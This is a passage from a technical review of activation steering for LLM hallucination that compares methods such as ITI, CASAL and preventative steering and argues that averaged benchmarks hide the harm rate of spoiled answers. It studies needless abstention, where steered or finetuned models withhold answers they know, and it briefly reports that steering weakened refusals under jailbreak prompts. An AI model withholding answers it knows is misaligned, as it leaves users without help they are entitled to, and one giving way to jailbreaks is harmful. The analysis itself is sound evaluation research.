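The main change with DoLa is that refusals fell from 38.1% of answers to 8.2%. The model instead gave more answers that were true and useful, but also six more false answers per hundred questions. Someone who wants information would prefer the DoLa results, though someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might not.

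Contrastive decoding, which subtracts a smaller model's predictions instead of an earlier layer's, shows the opposite pattern. On the same model, it scored 81.5% on truth by refusing 62.7% of the time, and its joint score was only 36.7%.

The joint score is the better summary of the two, but it can miss harm. It counts both refusals and falsehoods as failures, so it doesn't change when a refusal turns into a false claim, as happened with the dragon answer. To catch these changes, a researcher has to track true, false and withheld answers separately for each question.

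### The layers of a typical suite

ITI's evaluation includes a target benchmark, a measure of fluency, a test of general ability and a check on whether the gains transfer to other data. Later papers use various combinations of these four tests. Each test can miss damage to answers the model already gets right, for a different reason.

The target benchmark is usually difficult, so the model starts with few right answers that steering could turn wrong. LLaMA-7B answered only about 260 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions truthfully. Those questions were also chosen to elicit common misconceptions, so good results on them are weak evidence of how steering affects plain factual questions.

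Fluency measures detect a general breakdown. When Li and colleagues steered scattered components of the activations instead of whole heads, the share of true answers rose to 55.3%, more than standard ITI achieved, but cross-entropy rose to 4.01, so the typical probability of the next token fell below 2%. Isolated factual errors are much harder to detect this way. If one token in every hundred of ordinary text stated a fact, and steering halved the probability of each of those tokens, cross-entropy would rise by only 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007, less than the 0.03 rise from the random direction.

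For general ability, many papers use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Li and colleagues ran it with the directions and settings they had found on TruthfulQA, along with two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. All three scores rose, and they took the results on the factual questions as a sign that ITI does not hurt performance on other data. As a statement about averages, this is correct. But every spoiled answer is wrong after steering, so the averages limit the harm rate only through

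harm rate ≤ (1 − accuracy after) / accuracy before

| Test of ITI | Before | After | Highest harm rate the averages allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% | 100% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% | 9.9% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% | 100% |

The MMLU scores alone do not rule out a harm rate of 20%. They do not even rule out that steering spoiled every right answer and repaired enough others to end up ahead, though this is very unlikely. Only the TriviaQA score puts a useful limit on the harm rate, because the unsteered model already scored near the maximum. Researchers who want to use an average score to check for harm should choose a test on which the unsteered model does very well.

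LLaMA-7B's MMLU score of 35.7% is also a weak check because many of its right answers may be guesses. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model would score 35.7% if it knew about 14% of the answers and guessed the rest. More than half of its right answers would then be luck, and whether steering changed them would be little evidence of how steering affects knowledge.

The high TriviaQA score depends on the format. GPT-4 wrote one plausible false answer for each question, and the model got credit if it gave the true answer a higher probability. Roy and colleagues' models, which had to write their own answers to TriviaQA questions, scored far lower. Ranking the true answer above one false answer is much easier than writing it, because the model doesn't have to rule out every other possible answer. Steering could make a third answer more probable than both, and the model would still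 get credit for ranking the true answer above the false one.

Transfer tests mostly measure whether the intended improvement appears on new data. This is worth measuring because a vector that worked only on TruthfulQA would be of little use. But when the improvement transfers, any losses the vector causes can transfer with it.

### How often papers test related behaviour

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, reviewed the checks in twelve works on steering methods and benchmarks. They distinguish general abilities from "control properties", which are behaviours that steering should preserve and that are closely related to the one it targets. If the aim is to make a model follow a supplied passage, the control property is answering correctly from its own knowledge when there is no passage. They also looked for tests of control properties under altered conditions, such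 as misleading passages or prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

| Checked for side effects on | Works (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Fluency or coherence | 5 |
| General benchmark performance | 3 |
| Closely related behaviour | 1 fully, 1 partly |
| Closely related behaviour under altered conditions | 0 |

Three of the twelve did none of these checks. The two that tested related behaviour both studied refusal. One tested whether stopping a model from refusing harmless requests also made it comply with harmful ones, and the other tested roughly the reverse. So none of the twelve had this kind of control for hallucination.

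The table slightly understates how ITI was evaluated. Goyal and Daumé list only a coherence check for it, although Li and colleagues also ran MMLU. Correcting this would change the kind of general test recorded for one paper, but not the main finding. Twelve works are also a small sample, and several of them were about steering in general rather than truthfulness in particular.

Testing related behaviour is a clear improvement on the usual suite, and Goyal and Daumé did this in their experiment on following supplied text. But they still measured the steered score minus the unsteered score on each dataset, so lost and gained answers cancel out.

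### SteeringSafety

Another way to extend the suite is to test many more behaviours. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steer one behaviour at a time and measure the effects across 17 datasets. These cover seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour such as flattery, reasoning, honesty about facts, and moral and political judgement. They compare five steering methods on three main models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

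They treat output that contradicts or goes beyond a supplied passage separately from false answers to factual questions drawn from Wikipedia. Steering gave modest and inconsistent gains on both kinds of hallucination. On the factual questions, it had little effect on Gemma-2-2B or the Qwen models, but two methods raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 50% above its unsteered level.

To summarise side effects, Siu and colleagues compute what they call entanglement, over the n datasets outside the area being steered:

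entanglement = √[(1/n) · Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²]

They then divide each method's improvement on the target by its entanglement. For hallucination on Gemma-2-2B, four of the five methods had a negative ratio. Entanglement cannot be negative, so those four methods must have made hallucination worse on average.

Reasoning scores hardly changed under any kind of steering, with entanglement below 2%, while social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most. This is a serious problem for suites that rely on academic benchmarks, since they test the area where side effects were smallest. However, some of that stability may be an artefact, because one of the two reasoning sets consists of expert-level science questions. Models this small probably score close to guessing on those questions, which leaves little room for their scores to fall.

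Steering against unfaithful answers also shifted the models' political leanings, with Gemma-2-2B moving to the left and Llama-3.1-8B to the right. Few people would think to check for political shifts in a test of hallucination, and it would be hard to predict one model's side effects from another's.

Steering only the inputs that a detector selected did not reliably prevent side effects. Siu and colleagues found that this gating generally improved the balance between gains and side effects, but on Llama-3.1-8B, gated steering against unfaithful answers made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests and more openly biased.

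Entanglement is useful for finding areas that need a closer look, but much less useful for measuring harm. It squares the differences, so it counts improvements and losses alike. It also dilutes a loss confined to one area. If one of 16 datasets fell by ten points and the others did not change, entanglement would be 2.5 points. Like any comparison of dataset scores, it shows only the net change on each dataset.

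### When success means replacing a wrong answer

A paper's definition of success can determine whether its test includes questions the model already answers correctly. Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, put an instruction before each question and multiply the model's attention to it. For TriviaQA, they define success as replacing a previously incorrect answer with the expected one. Taken literally, this definition counts the wrong answers that steering corrects but, like Roy and colleagues' correction rate, ignores the right answers that it spoils.

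Their results do not fit that definition. Guardieiro and colleagues report a success score of 0.52 on TriviaQA for the unsteered Llama 3 8B, which cannot have replaced any of its own wrong answers. The score makes sense only if it is ordinary accuracy on a test set that includes questions the model already got right. Steering's effect on those questions therefore counts toward the score, but they do not report it separately.

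Read as accuracy, the scores are not encouraging for steering. None of the eight methods that change the model's activations or attention beat 0.52. Their own method matched it, and the other seven scored between 0.38 and 0.51. When accuracy falls, the net loss sets a minimum for the harm rate:

harm rate ≥ (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

For the method that scored 0.38, this gives at least 27%. The error ranges overlap and are wide, about 0.10 either way, so the true loss could be much smaller. If every method answered the same questions, pairing the answers would make the comparison more precise, because the questions on which nothing changed would no longer add noise.

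### The case for general benchmarks

Researchers have good reasons to rely on general benchmarks. They come with answer keys and standard scoring software, so testing requires little beyond running the model. Everyone uses the same questions, so results can be compared between papers. A control set of questions the model already gets right differs from model to model, so two harm rates may rest on quite different questions. General benchmarks also catch methods that damage a model badly, and a clear fall in the score means that some right answers were lost.

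These reasons justify keeping the benchmarks, but not reporting only their averages. Anyone who has run MMLU with and without steering already has two answers to every question. Comparing each pair of answers gives the repair and harm rates with almost no extra work, and the average can stay in the table for comparison. Li and colleagues did most of this for TruthfulQA in 2023, when they sorted all 817 questions by outcome.

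Controls close to the target behaviour take more work, because someone has to decide what steering should leave unchanged, find suitable inputs and grade the answers. For a method like ITI, these controls might be plain factual questions on the same subjects as the misconceptions, answered in the model's own words. Reasoning scores moved so little in SteeringSafety that a modest set of such questions would probably reveal more about harm than another general exam.

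## Facts the model already knows: answers lost and answers withheld

Plain factual questions work as controls only if the model knows the answers, and models differ in what they know. Some researchers therefore ask each question several times before steering to see whether the model can answer it at all. This also separates errors on facts the model knows from errors on facts it never learned, which steering is unlikely to supply. Steering can make the model give a wrong answer to a question it could answer before, or withhold the right one.

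### Sorting questions by what the model knows

The WACK method, named for "wrong answer despite correct knowledge", comes from *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024). The researchers sampled five answers to each question, mainly from Llama-2-7B. They classed a fact as unknown to the model if no answer was right, undecided if one to three were, and known if four or five were. They kept only the questions about known facts.

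Next, to produce errors on those questions, they opened the prompt with three question-and-answer pairs, either all true or all false (giving helium as the element with the symbol H, for instance). A question counted as a hallucination if the model got it right after the true pairs but ranked the right answer lower among possible tokens after the false ones. If that answer's rank did not change, the question counted as grounded.

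The prompts with false pairs labelled every answer "wrong answer", including the one the model had to fill in. When Llama named green as the colour between red and yellow, it was arguably following the prompt, so errors like this are weak evidence about ordinary use.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, used more natural prompts and three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They collected six answers to each question, one by always taking the most likely token and five by sampling. They counted a question as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none was, and left out the 3–5% of questions with mixed answers. About two-thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions counted as known for each model.

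They then asked the models the known questions again with different prompts. Some prompts asked for accuracy, while others imitated a persona or an ordinary user asking for help. The models now got 4–6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7–14% of those from Natural Questions. These are the errors made despite knowledge. Llama, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the first round, but named the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses. The known questions that a model still got right form the factual set, which supplies the control inputs.

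A question enters the factual set only after the model has answered it correctly seven times. The set is therefore biased towards firm answers with wide margins, which steering is less likely to make wrong. The set also differs greatly between models. Even on questions in both models' sets, the two models' lists of errors had a similarity of only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical lists.

### Repairs and losses on known facts

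Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues used steering to check whether they had correctly separated errors made despite knowledge from errors made for lack of it. If they had, steering should correct many of the first kind and few of the second. They built a separate steering vector for each kind of error from the difference between average activations for right and wrong answers. As in ITI, they steered 48 attention heads, with a strength of 5. The ranges below cover three models and four types of prompt.

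| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors despite knowledge: corrected | 13.4–21.2% | 7.3–23.2% |
| Factual set: spoiled by the same vector | 1.0–4.5% | 1.5–6.7% |
| Errors for lack of knowledge: corrected | 4.7–7.5% | 2.2–6.9% |
| Factual set: spoiled by the same vector | 0.6–2.9% | 0.8–6.8% |

The gap between the two repair rates supports the sorting. But steering also corrected a few answers about facts the model supposedly didn't know. This could mean that six attempts failed to reveal some of what the model knew, or that any disturbance occasionally produces a lucky answer. Testing a random steering direction would have helped tell these explanations apart.

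Right answers greatly outnumber errors on questions the model knows, so steering can spoil more answers than it corrects even when the harm rate is a few per cent and the repair rate is 15 or 20%. With the everyday prompts, Llama got about 52 of every 1,000 known TriviaQA questions wrong and 948 right. Steering had a repair rate of 15.8% and a harm rate of 3.0%, so it would correct about 8 answers and spoil about 29. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless call the effect on the factual set minimal.

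The same calculation gives a net loss on known questions in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, prompt type and dataset. Some of these losses are small enough to be chance, since each test group had at most 200 questions. The researchers used this steering to test their categories and did not propose it as a remedy, so the losses don't count against their main finding.

Where the vector is added matters even more. In a preliminary run with Llama on Natural Questions, the researchers compared several parts of the model, including the MLP blocks, which process each token position separately. The last column is the break-even accuracy, repair / (repair + harm).

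| Where steered, and strength | Errors despite knowledge corrected | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, 5 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 85% |
| Attention heads, 10 | 28.6% | 10.4% | 73% |
| Attention layers, 5 | 15.5% | 7.1% | 68% |
| MLP blocks, 5 | 32.1% | 15.5% | 67% |
| MLP blocks, 10 | 13.1% | 70.2% | 16% |
| Residual stream, 5 or 10 | 0% | 100% | – |

Steering the MLP blocks gave the most corrections, but the researchers chose the attention heads at a strength of 5 because that setting did the least damage. They could make this choice only because they had a factual set. Even so, Llama's accuracy on known questions was already about 88% with these prompts, which is above the break-even figure for every setting.

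Steering the residual stream lost every right answer and corrected no wrong ones. A strength of 1 would move the average wrong case to the position of the average right one, so a strength of 5 goes far past it. The researchers also steered five layers, and the residual stream carries each layer's addition forward to the next. This accumulation probably explains why steering the residual stream did much more damage than steering the attention heads.

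### Constant and selective steering

The WACK experiments had shown the same problem a year earlier and included a possible solution. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues compared constant steering, which changes the same parts of the model on every question, with selective steering, which changes a part only on questions where a detector classifies that part's activations as leading to a hallucination. Selective steering ignores detectors that are less than 65% accurate.

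The TriviaQA test set was half hallucinations and half grounded answers, and Llama-2-7B scored 49.4% on it without steering.

| Part steered | Constant | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 57.0% | 55.6% |
| MLP blocks | 50.1% | 49.4% |
| Attention heads | 51.4% | 49.8% |
| Residual stream | 13.9% | 62.2% |

Selective steering made little difference except in the residual stream, where it turned the worst result into the best. Constant steering there must have spoiled at least 72% of the right answers on average, though results varied a good deal between runs. It often wrecked the text altogether. Asked which city has the Manneken Pis statue, the model counted upwards from 1 with constant steering and answered "Brussels" with selective steering. Perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) on Wikipedia text rose from 8.4 to 86 with constant steering but only to 8.5 with selective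 steering.

These scores pool both halves of the test set, so they can't be used to calculate a harm rate for the successful version. A rise from 49.4% to 62.2% could come from correcting 25% of the wrong answers and spoiling none of the right ones, or equally from correcting 45% of the wrong answers and spoiling 20% of the right ones. The even split also makes errors far more common than they would be in use. When the researchers reweighted their results to match the full dataset, they found the same trends, but weaker.

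### Facts learned by finetuning

A true statement about an event after the model's training cutoff resembles an invented one, because neither matches anything the model has learned. Finetuning on true statements of this kind can teach the model those facts, but it can also make the model more likely to make unsupported claims in general.

The researchers who developed preventative steering tested it on this problem, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had another model write 1,000 facts from after December 2023 and rephrase each as 20 short conversations for finetuning. They tested recall by asking about each fact in a new wording. They also had a judge model score 200 answers to 20 other questions for hallucination, on a scale from 0 to 100.

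Before finetuning, the model got about 6% of the new facts right, since older facts made some of them easy to guess. Finetuning raised this to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. The researchers compared two ways of undoing the increase:

- Run-time steering pushes the finished model's activations away from hallucination.
- Preventative steering pushes activations towards hallucination, but only during finetuning. The vector supplies a shift that the training data would otherwise teach, so the weights have less reason to learn it. After training, the researchers remove the vector and the shift goes with it.

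They tried a range of strengths for each method. Run-time steering returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20 at a strength of 2.0, where accuracy on the new facts was 37%. Preventative steering did so at 1.25, where accuracy was 79%. Comparing the methods at equal hallucination scores is a good design, because a method could otherwise appear to preserve more accuracy just because it reduced hallucination less. The match is approximate, since the score is based on 20 questions.

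The fall from 93% to 37% means that run-time steering had a harm rate of at least 60% on the new facts. The 79% figure is not quite comparable because it comes from a separately trained model, which may never have learned the missing facts.

The difference probably arises because the new facts partly depend on the same readiness to make unfamiliar statements. Subtracting that readiness after training would then remove some of the facts too, while preventative steering lets the model learn them without it. But run-time steering, which the researchers applied at every layer, also lowered MMLU scores substantially, so some of the loss looks like general damage. The researchers also didn't separate false answers from refusals, and a model steered away from hallucination might decline a question about a recent event even if it had learned the answer.

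Preventative steering also seemed safe on ordinary medical training data that did not itself cause hallucination. The hallucination score fell from its usual level to nearly zero, and MMLU scores barely changed. But MMLU is multiple choice, with four options per question, so a model that had started to decline open questions could still keep its score.

### Measuring needless abstention

Most factual errors in HACK came from missing knowledge. For Llama on TriviaQA, questions the model didn't know the answer to made up 31% of the total, while those it got wrong despite knowing the answer made up only about 3%. When the model doesn't know the answer, abstaining is often the best realistic result, but it may also start abstaining on questions it could answer.

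Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, proposed a measure of this. They taught models to admit ignorance by finetuning, but the measure suits steering equally well. It adds abstention as a third outcome to the comparison before and after. Of the questions that the model first answered correctly, let k be the number it still gets right, w the number it now gets wrong and a the number on which it now abstains. Then

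over-conservativeness = a / (k + w + a)

If a withheld answer counts as harm, the harm rate is

harm rate = (w + a) / (k + w + a)

so over-conservativeness is the part of the harm rate that comes from refusals. A companion measure, prudence, takes the questions that the model answered correctly neither before nor after, and gives the share on which it now abstains. The honesty score is the average of prudence and (1 − over-conservativeness).

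A model that never abstains gets a perfect 0 for over-conservativeness, even if it gives many more wrong answers than before. Yang, Chern and colleagues tested LLaMA2-Chat-13B on 1,000 questions it already answered correctly. After ordinary finetuning on trivia answers, its over-conservativeness was still 0, but its accuracy had fallen from 100% to 87.7%. The loss is visible because they report accuracy alongside the other scores.

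A model can get a high honesty score even when it withholds many right answers. On TriviaQA, the training method with the highest honesty score, 75.9%, was also the most over-conservative, withholding 15.9% of the answers the model originally got right. The model had originally answered 73.7% of the questions correctly, so it now withheld about 12 right answers per 100 questions. On a set drawn from Natural Questions, the same method again had the highest honesty score and withheld 24.4% of the right answers.

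Some of these refusals included the right answer, because the grading rule counted any response with a phrase such as "I'm not familiar with" as an abstention. On the 1,000 known questions, this method produced 94 abstentions by that rule, but only 38 responses lacked the right answer, so at least 56 of the abstentions included it.

### Training abstention into the weights

In CASAL, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, combine abstention with steering. They sample ten answers to each question and call it known if at least seven are right, or unknown if at least seven are wrong. The steering vector v runs from the average activation for known questions to the average for unknown ones, measured at the last token of the question. Each question then gets a target activation:

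target for an unknown question = h + αv

target for a known question = h − αv

They train a small part of one layer to produce these targets, so the model needs no steering at run time. The layer learns to push known and unknown questions apart, whereas a constant vector pushes every question the same way.

The hallucination rate in this work is the share of unknown questions that the model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. The results below are from parts of two datasets not used for training.

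| | PopQA before | PopQA after | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, unknown questions | 74.4% | 23.4% | 50.7% | 32.4% |
| Refusals, known questions | 18.2% | 19.1% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| Accuracy, known questions | 91.1% | 84.3% | 95.8% | 90.1% |

CASAL greatly reduced hallucination, especially on PopQA, but accuracy on known questions also fell, by nearly seven points on PopQA and nearly six on TriviaQA. Another test by Yang, Qiu and colleagues found almost no loss on TriviaQA, but their statement that CASAL does not degrade performance on known questions is still too generous. More conventional finetuning methods lost about as much accuracy or more. The MMLU score stayed at 68.0% throughout, so it did not reflect these losses.

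Before training, the refusal rate and accuracy on known questions add up to more than 100%, so accuracy probably covers only the questions the model attempted. If so, correct answers per 100 known questions fell from about 75 to 68 on PopQA and from 88 to 80 on TriviaQA.

CASAL also seemed to transfer well. A model trained with it on TriviaQA had a hallucination rate of 11.7% on a different dataset, EntityQA, compared with a reported 50.7% for the original model. However, the original model's reported hallucination rate and accuracy on EntityQA match its TriviaQA figures to two decimal places, and the accuracy differs from an EntityQA baseline elsewhere in the paper (95.8% against 88.6%). The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

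For comparison, the researchers applied constant run-time steering, using the contrastive method of Panickssery and colleagues. It reduced hallucination about as well, but accuracy on known questions fell from roughly 90% to 10% when they steered at layer 30. Layer 30 is an extreme case, since both methods reduced hallucination most at layers 10 to 20. What happened to the lost answers is unclear, because the researchers report in one place that refusals rose significantly in later layers and in another that they stayed at about 10–15%.

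### Fewer false statements or fewer answers

A model can hallucinate less simply by answering fewer questions. Suppose it gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 400 wrong, and then begins to refuse one question in four at random. Its wrong answers fall from 400 to 300 and its right answers from 600 to 450. Both fall by 25%, and the model is no better at recognising what it doesn't know. A model's refusals are better than random only if they remove a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

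CASAL passes this test easily on PopQA, where it removed more than two-thirds of the wrong answers to unknown questions and lost roughly 8% of the right answers to known ones. The most prudent method in *Alignment for Honesty* also passes, but by a smaller margin.

Abstaining whenever the model is uncertain is less reliable. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from errors the model made despite knowing the answer. A model that abstained below this threshold would still have made 9–43% of those errors, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty, and would have withheld many right answers.

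Huang recommends measuring answer coverage, the share of questions that receive an answer, separately from correctness. TruthfulQA's informativeness score serves a similar purpose. Without such a figure, accuracy can mislead, as in a test where CASAL trained a model to identify dishes from photographs. Accuracy on known questions rose from 76.7% to 90.4%, but so did refusals, from 13.9% to 25.4%. If accuracy again covers only attempted questions, the number of right answers per 100 known questions rose only from 66 to 67.

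How often a model should abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. The most prudent method in *Alignment for Honesty* withheld about 12 right answers per 100 TriviaQA questions and replaced at most 18 wrong ones with an admission of ignorance. Ignoring any other changes in the answers, that trade benefits the user only if a wrong answer does at least two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good.

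## Steering a model to follow supplied text

Many applications put a document in the prompt because the model's own knowledge may be out of date. If the model ignores the document and answers from memory, its output is a faithfulness hallucination. Steering can make a model rely more on the document, but it may then also rely on a document that doesn't answer the question. Goyal and Daumé tested for this. Their audit of earlier work found almost no tests of closely related behaviour.

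### One question, three prompts

They used NQ-Swap, a dataset made from Natural Questions. It pairs each question with an original passage and with an updated passage that gives a different answer. One question asks who won the NCAA basketball championship, the American college title, in 1994. The Arkansas Razorbacks did, and the model is supposed to remember this. Goyal and Daumé tested three versions of each prompt:

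| Supplied with the question | Answer counted as right |
|---|---|
| Updated passage: the Duke Blue Devils won in 1994 | Duke Blue Devils |
| No passage | Arkansas Razorbacks |
| Distractor: the Kentucky Wildcats won in 1996 | Arkansas Razorbacks |

The first version tests the behaviour that steering is meant to improve. The updated passage is false, so the answer counted as right is faithful to the passage but untrue. The false passage stands in for the more useful case of a fact that has changed since the model's training.

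The other two versions are controls. Goyal and Daumé wrote the distractors by hand, keeping to the topic of the question without answering it. They graded by exact match with the expected answer, so a steered model that replied "the passage does not give the 1994 winner" would be marked wrong, although that reply is faithful to the passage.

### Building the vectors

Goyal and Daumé used 256 examples for training and 100 for choosing settings. The positive training examples pair a prompt containing an updated passage with the updated answer, and the negative ones pair the same prompt with the original answer. To preserve the model's use of its own knowledge, they added further positive examples in which the prompt is a question with no passage and the answer is the original one.

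They compared five ways of turning these examples into a steering direction:

- Difference in means gives the ordinary averaged steering vector.
- The linear probe method uses the weights of a probe trained to separate the positive examples from the negative ones.
- A supervised steering vector comes from training the vector itself, so that adding it makes the positive answers more probable.
- ReFT-r1 combines the last two objectives, and the amount it adds depends on the current activations.
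- Partial orthogonalisation finds one direction for the behaviour to change and another for the behaviour to keep. It takes some of the overlap with the second out of the first, then removes the resulting direction from the activations.

The added examples do different work in different methods. Suppose that half the positive examples have no passage. The difference in means is then

v = ½(μ_updated − μ_original) + ½(μ_none − μ_original)

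where μ_updated and μ_original are the average activations for the updated passage followed by the updated or the original answer, and μ_none is the average for the original answer with no passage. The second term mixes in a shift from "passage present" towards "no passage". Nothing in the formula checks that v leaves the no-passage answers alone. The supervised vector does get such a check, since its training adds the vector to the no-passage prompts as well and favours the original answer there.

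Goyal and Daumé also chose the steering strength and position to balance the target behaviour against the behaviour they wanted to keep. So the no-passage behaviour influenced both the vectors and their settings, while the distractors influenced neither.

### Gains on updated passages, losses on distractors

The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Each test used 500 questions, and the results are averages over three runs.

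Steering Llama-8B with a difference-in-means vector raised its accuracy on updated passages from 35% to 52%. Accuracy barely changed with no passage, going from 49% to 48%, but fell from 46% to 25% with a distractor. Without steering, the distractor lowered accuracy by only three points compared with no passage.

This did not show up on the general benchmarks, where the same vector raised the MMLU score by seven points and left the school mathematics score unchanged.

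The other methods and models followed the same pattern. Each range below covers the five methods, in percentage points.

| Model | Updated passage: before | Change | No passage: before | Change | Distractor: before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 35% | +17 to +22 | 49% | −6 to +3 | 46% | −25 to −21 |
| Qwen-7B | 55% | +21 to +27 | 42% | −3 to +5 | 25% | −24 to −17 |
| Llama-3B | 52% | +8 to +15 | 32% | −7 to 0 | 22% | −18 to −14 |
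| Gemma-2B | 55% | +8 to +14 | 18% | −4 to +2 | 14% | −13 to −10 |

All 20 combinations of model and method improved on updated passages and got worse on distractors. In a separate experiment, Goyal and Daumé steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. They likewise found that steering largely preserved refusals of plainly harmful requests but weakened them when the prompt included a jailbreak, which is text designed to defeat the model's safeguards.

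The losses in points understate the damage to the weaker models. Gemma-2B lost only 10 to 13 points, but it started with just 14. The net losses imply a harm rate of at least 71% to 93% for Gemma-2B and 68% to 96% for Qwen-7B, depending on the method. Even in the mildest case, Llama-8B with difference in means, steering spoiled at least 46% of the previously correct answers.

Whether steering is worthwhile here depends on how often the supplied passage is irrelevant. If every passage were either an update or a distractor, the Llama-8B vector would raise overall accuracy as long as distractors made up less than 17/(17 + 21), or about 45%, of passages. Across the 20 combinations, this threshold ranges from 36% to 56%. A decent search system might well keep the share of distractors below that. But many retrieved passages agree with what the model remembers, and Goyal and Daumé report no results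 for those, although their dataset includes them.

### Why the no-passage control missed the damage

With no passage in the prompt, there is no supplied answer for the model to copy. A simple model of the competition between memory and passage shows how much this matters. Let M be the support that memory gives the remembered answer, C the support that the passage gives its own answer, and λ the weight the model places on the passage. The remembered answer then has a margin of

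margin = M − λC

and the model gives that answer when the margin is positive. Suppose that steering works by raising λ from 1 to 2. With invented numbers, M = 2.5 throughout:

| Prompt | C | Margin at λ = 1 | Margin at λ = 2 | Answer after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated passage | 2.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | Duke (right) |
| No passage | 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 | Arkansas (right) |
| Distractor | 1.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 | Kentucky (wrong) |

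The no-passage margin cannot change, no matter how large λ is. That control can detect general damage to the model's memory, but it does not test whether the model can distinguish a relevant passage from an irrelevant one.

Weaker steering would have worked for this question, because the model answers all three prompts correctly at any λ between 1.25 and 1.67. But if the model remembers another fact more strongly, with M = 4, the same passages require a λ between 2 and 2.67, so no single value works for both questions.

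Real steering adds a vector instead of adjusting the weight λ, so the account based on λ depends on whether the vector makes the model use passages in general. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that it can in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*. They took the difference between average activations for questions alone and for the same questions with a passage. Moving along this direction favours either the model's memory or the passage, depending on which way one moves. They built one version of the direction from passages that contradicted the model's memory and another from irrelevant passages. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 would mean the same direction.

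Some of that similarity must come from the method, since both versions use the same no-passage average in their subtraction. But the irrelevant-passage vector also worked to some extent. On MacNoise, a set of questions with altered passages, it raised the share of answers taken from the passage from 27.4% to 34.0%, while the vector built from contradictions raised it to 44.5%. The irrelevant-passage vector had a similar but weaker effect on two of the other three datasets and lowered the share on the third. The direction that makes the model use a passage therefore seems to overlap heavily with one that represents whether a passage is present.

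Goyal and Daumé recorded only whether the answer matched the original one, so their data don't show what the model answered instead. Some of the changed answers may have been "Kentucky Wildcats", and others may have been refusals or unrelated errors.

### Losses that the average can hide

The no-passage result also has a weakness: it is an average over all 500 questions, so answers that steering corrects can offset answers that it breaks. Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 49% to 48%, or from 245 right answers to 240. That drop is consistent with steering breaking 2% of the answers that were originally right, but also with it breaking 20% of them.

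Three of the five methods raised Qwen-7B's no-passage accuracy by five points, which requires at least 25 repairs, even though steering supplies no new facts. Some of these repairs may only have changed the wording, since exact match rejects a right answer in the wrong form. Whatever their cause, this many repairs can cancel out real losses.

Lou and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without a passage, so any drop in accuracy is harm. They then applied their vector at the strengths they used elsewhere, with no contradicting passage in the prompt.

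| Dataset | Right answers lost, steering towards the passage | Right answers lost, steering towards memory |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 14.5% | 2.0% |
| MacNoise | 13.3% | 19.2% |
| MemoTrap | 8.9% | 15.8% |
| CounterFact | 8.3% | 11.2% |

These losses are much larger than most of the no-passage changes that Goyal and Daumé report. The vectors, strengths and questions differ, so we can't infer from these losses what happened in the earlier experiment, but an average could conceal losses of this size. At a harm rate of 8% to 15%, Llama-8B would lose about 20 to 36 of its 245 right answers, and correcting 15 to 31 wrong answers would leave a net loss of five.

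In the last column, steering towards memory spoiled more answers on three datasets than steering towards the passage did. This is surprising because the model was already answering from memory, so steering it that way should have been harmless. Much of the loss may therefore come from general disturbance, unrelated to which source the model prefers. Testing a random direction on the same questions would have helped to show how much.

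Lou and colleagues describe the result as retaining substantial accuracy, which is fair, though steering still loses one right answer in eight. The vector also raised average scores on all seven of the harder benchmarks they tried. The largest gains were on RGB, where the supplied passages are deliberately false and a model scores by repeating them. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 62% to 82% there. On CRAG, whose web passages are often stale or only partly relevant, the four models gained between one and three points. Evidently, steering towards the passage doesn't always lower the average score when some of the passages are poor.

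### Deciding question by question

If no single setting suits every question, the steering direction can vary with the question. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *TASK Memory*, do this for AI agents that store facts as written notes. They put a correct note in the prompt and looked for two opposite errors. A model may fail to use the note and give an outdated answer it learned earlier, or it may apply the note to the wrong subject. For instance, if a note gives one person's new employer, the model may name that employer when asked where someone else works. Zhao and Wu call the question about the other person a neighbour, because it shares the note's relation (employer) but not its subject, so the note is a distractor for that question.

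Each note has two steering vectors. One, v⁺, pushes the model to adopt the note, and the other, v⁻, pushes it to answer as if the note were absent. A gate chooses between them:

h′ = h + g·v⁺ + (1 − g)·v⁻, where g is 1 if the question is about the note's subject and 0 otherwise

To set g, Zhao and Wu compute a key for each note from the model's activations at the end of the subject's name. They compare it with the activations for each token of a new question and take the best match. They set the threshold midway between the weakest match on prompts about the subject and the strongest match on prompts that ask the same thing about other subjects.

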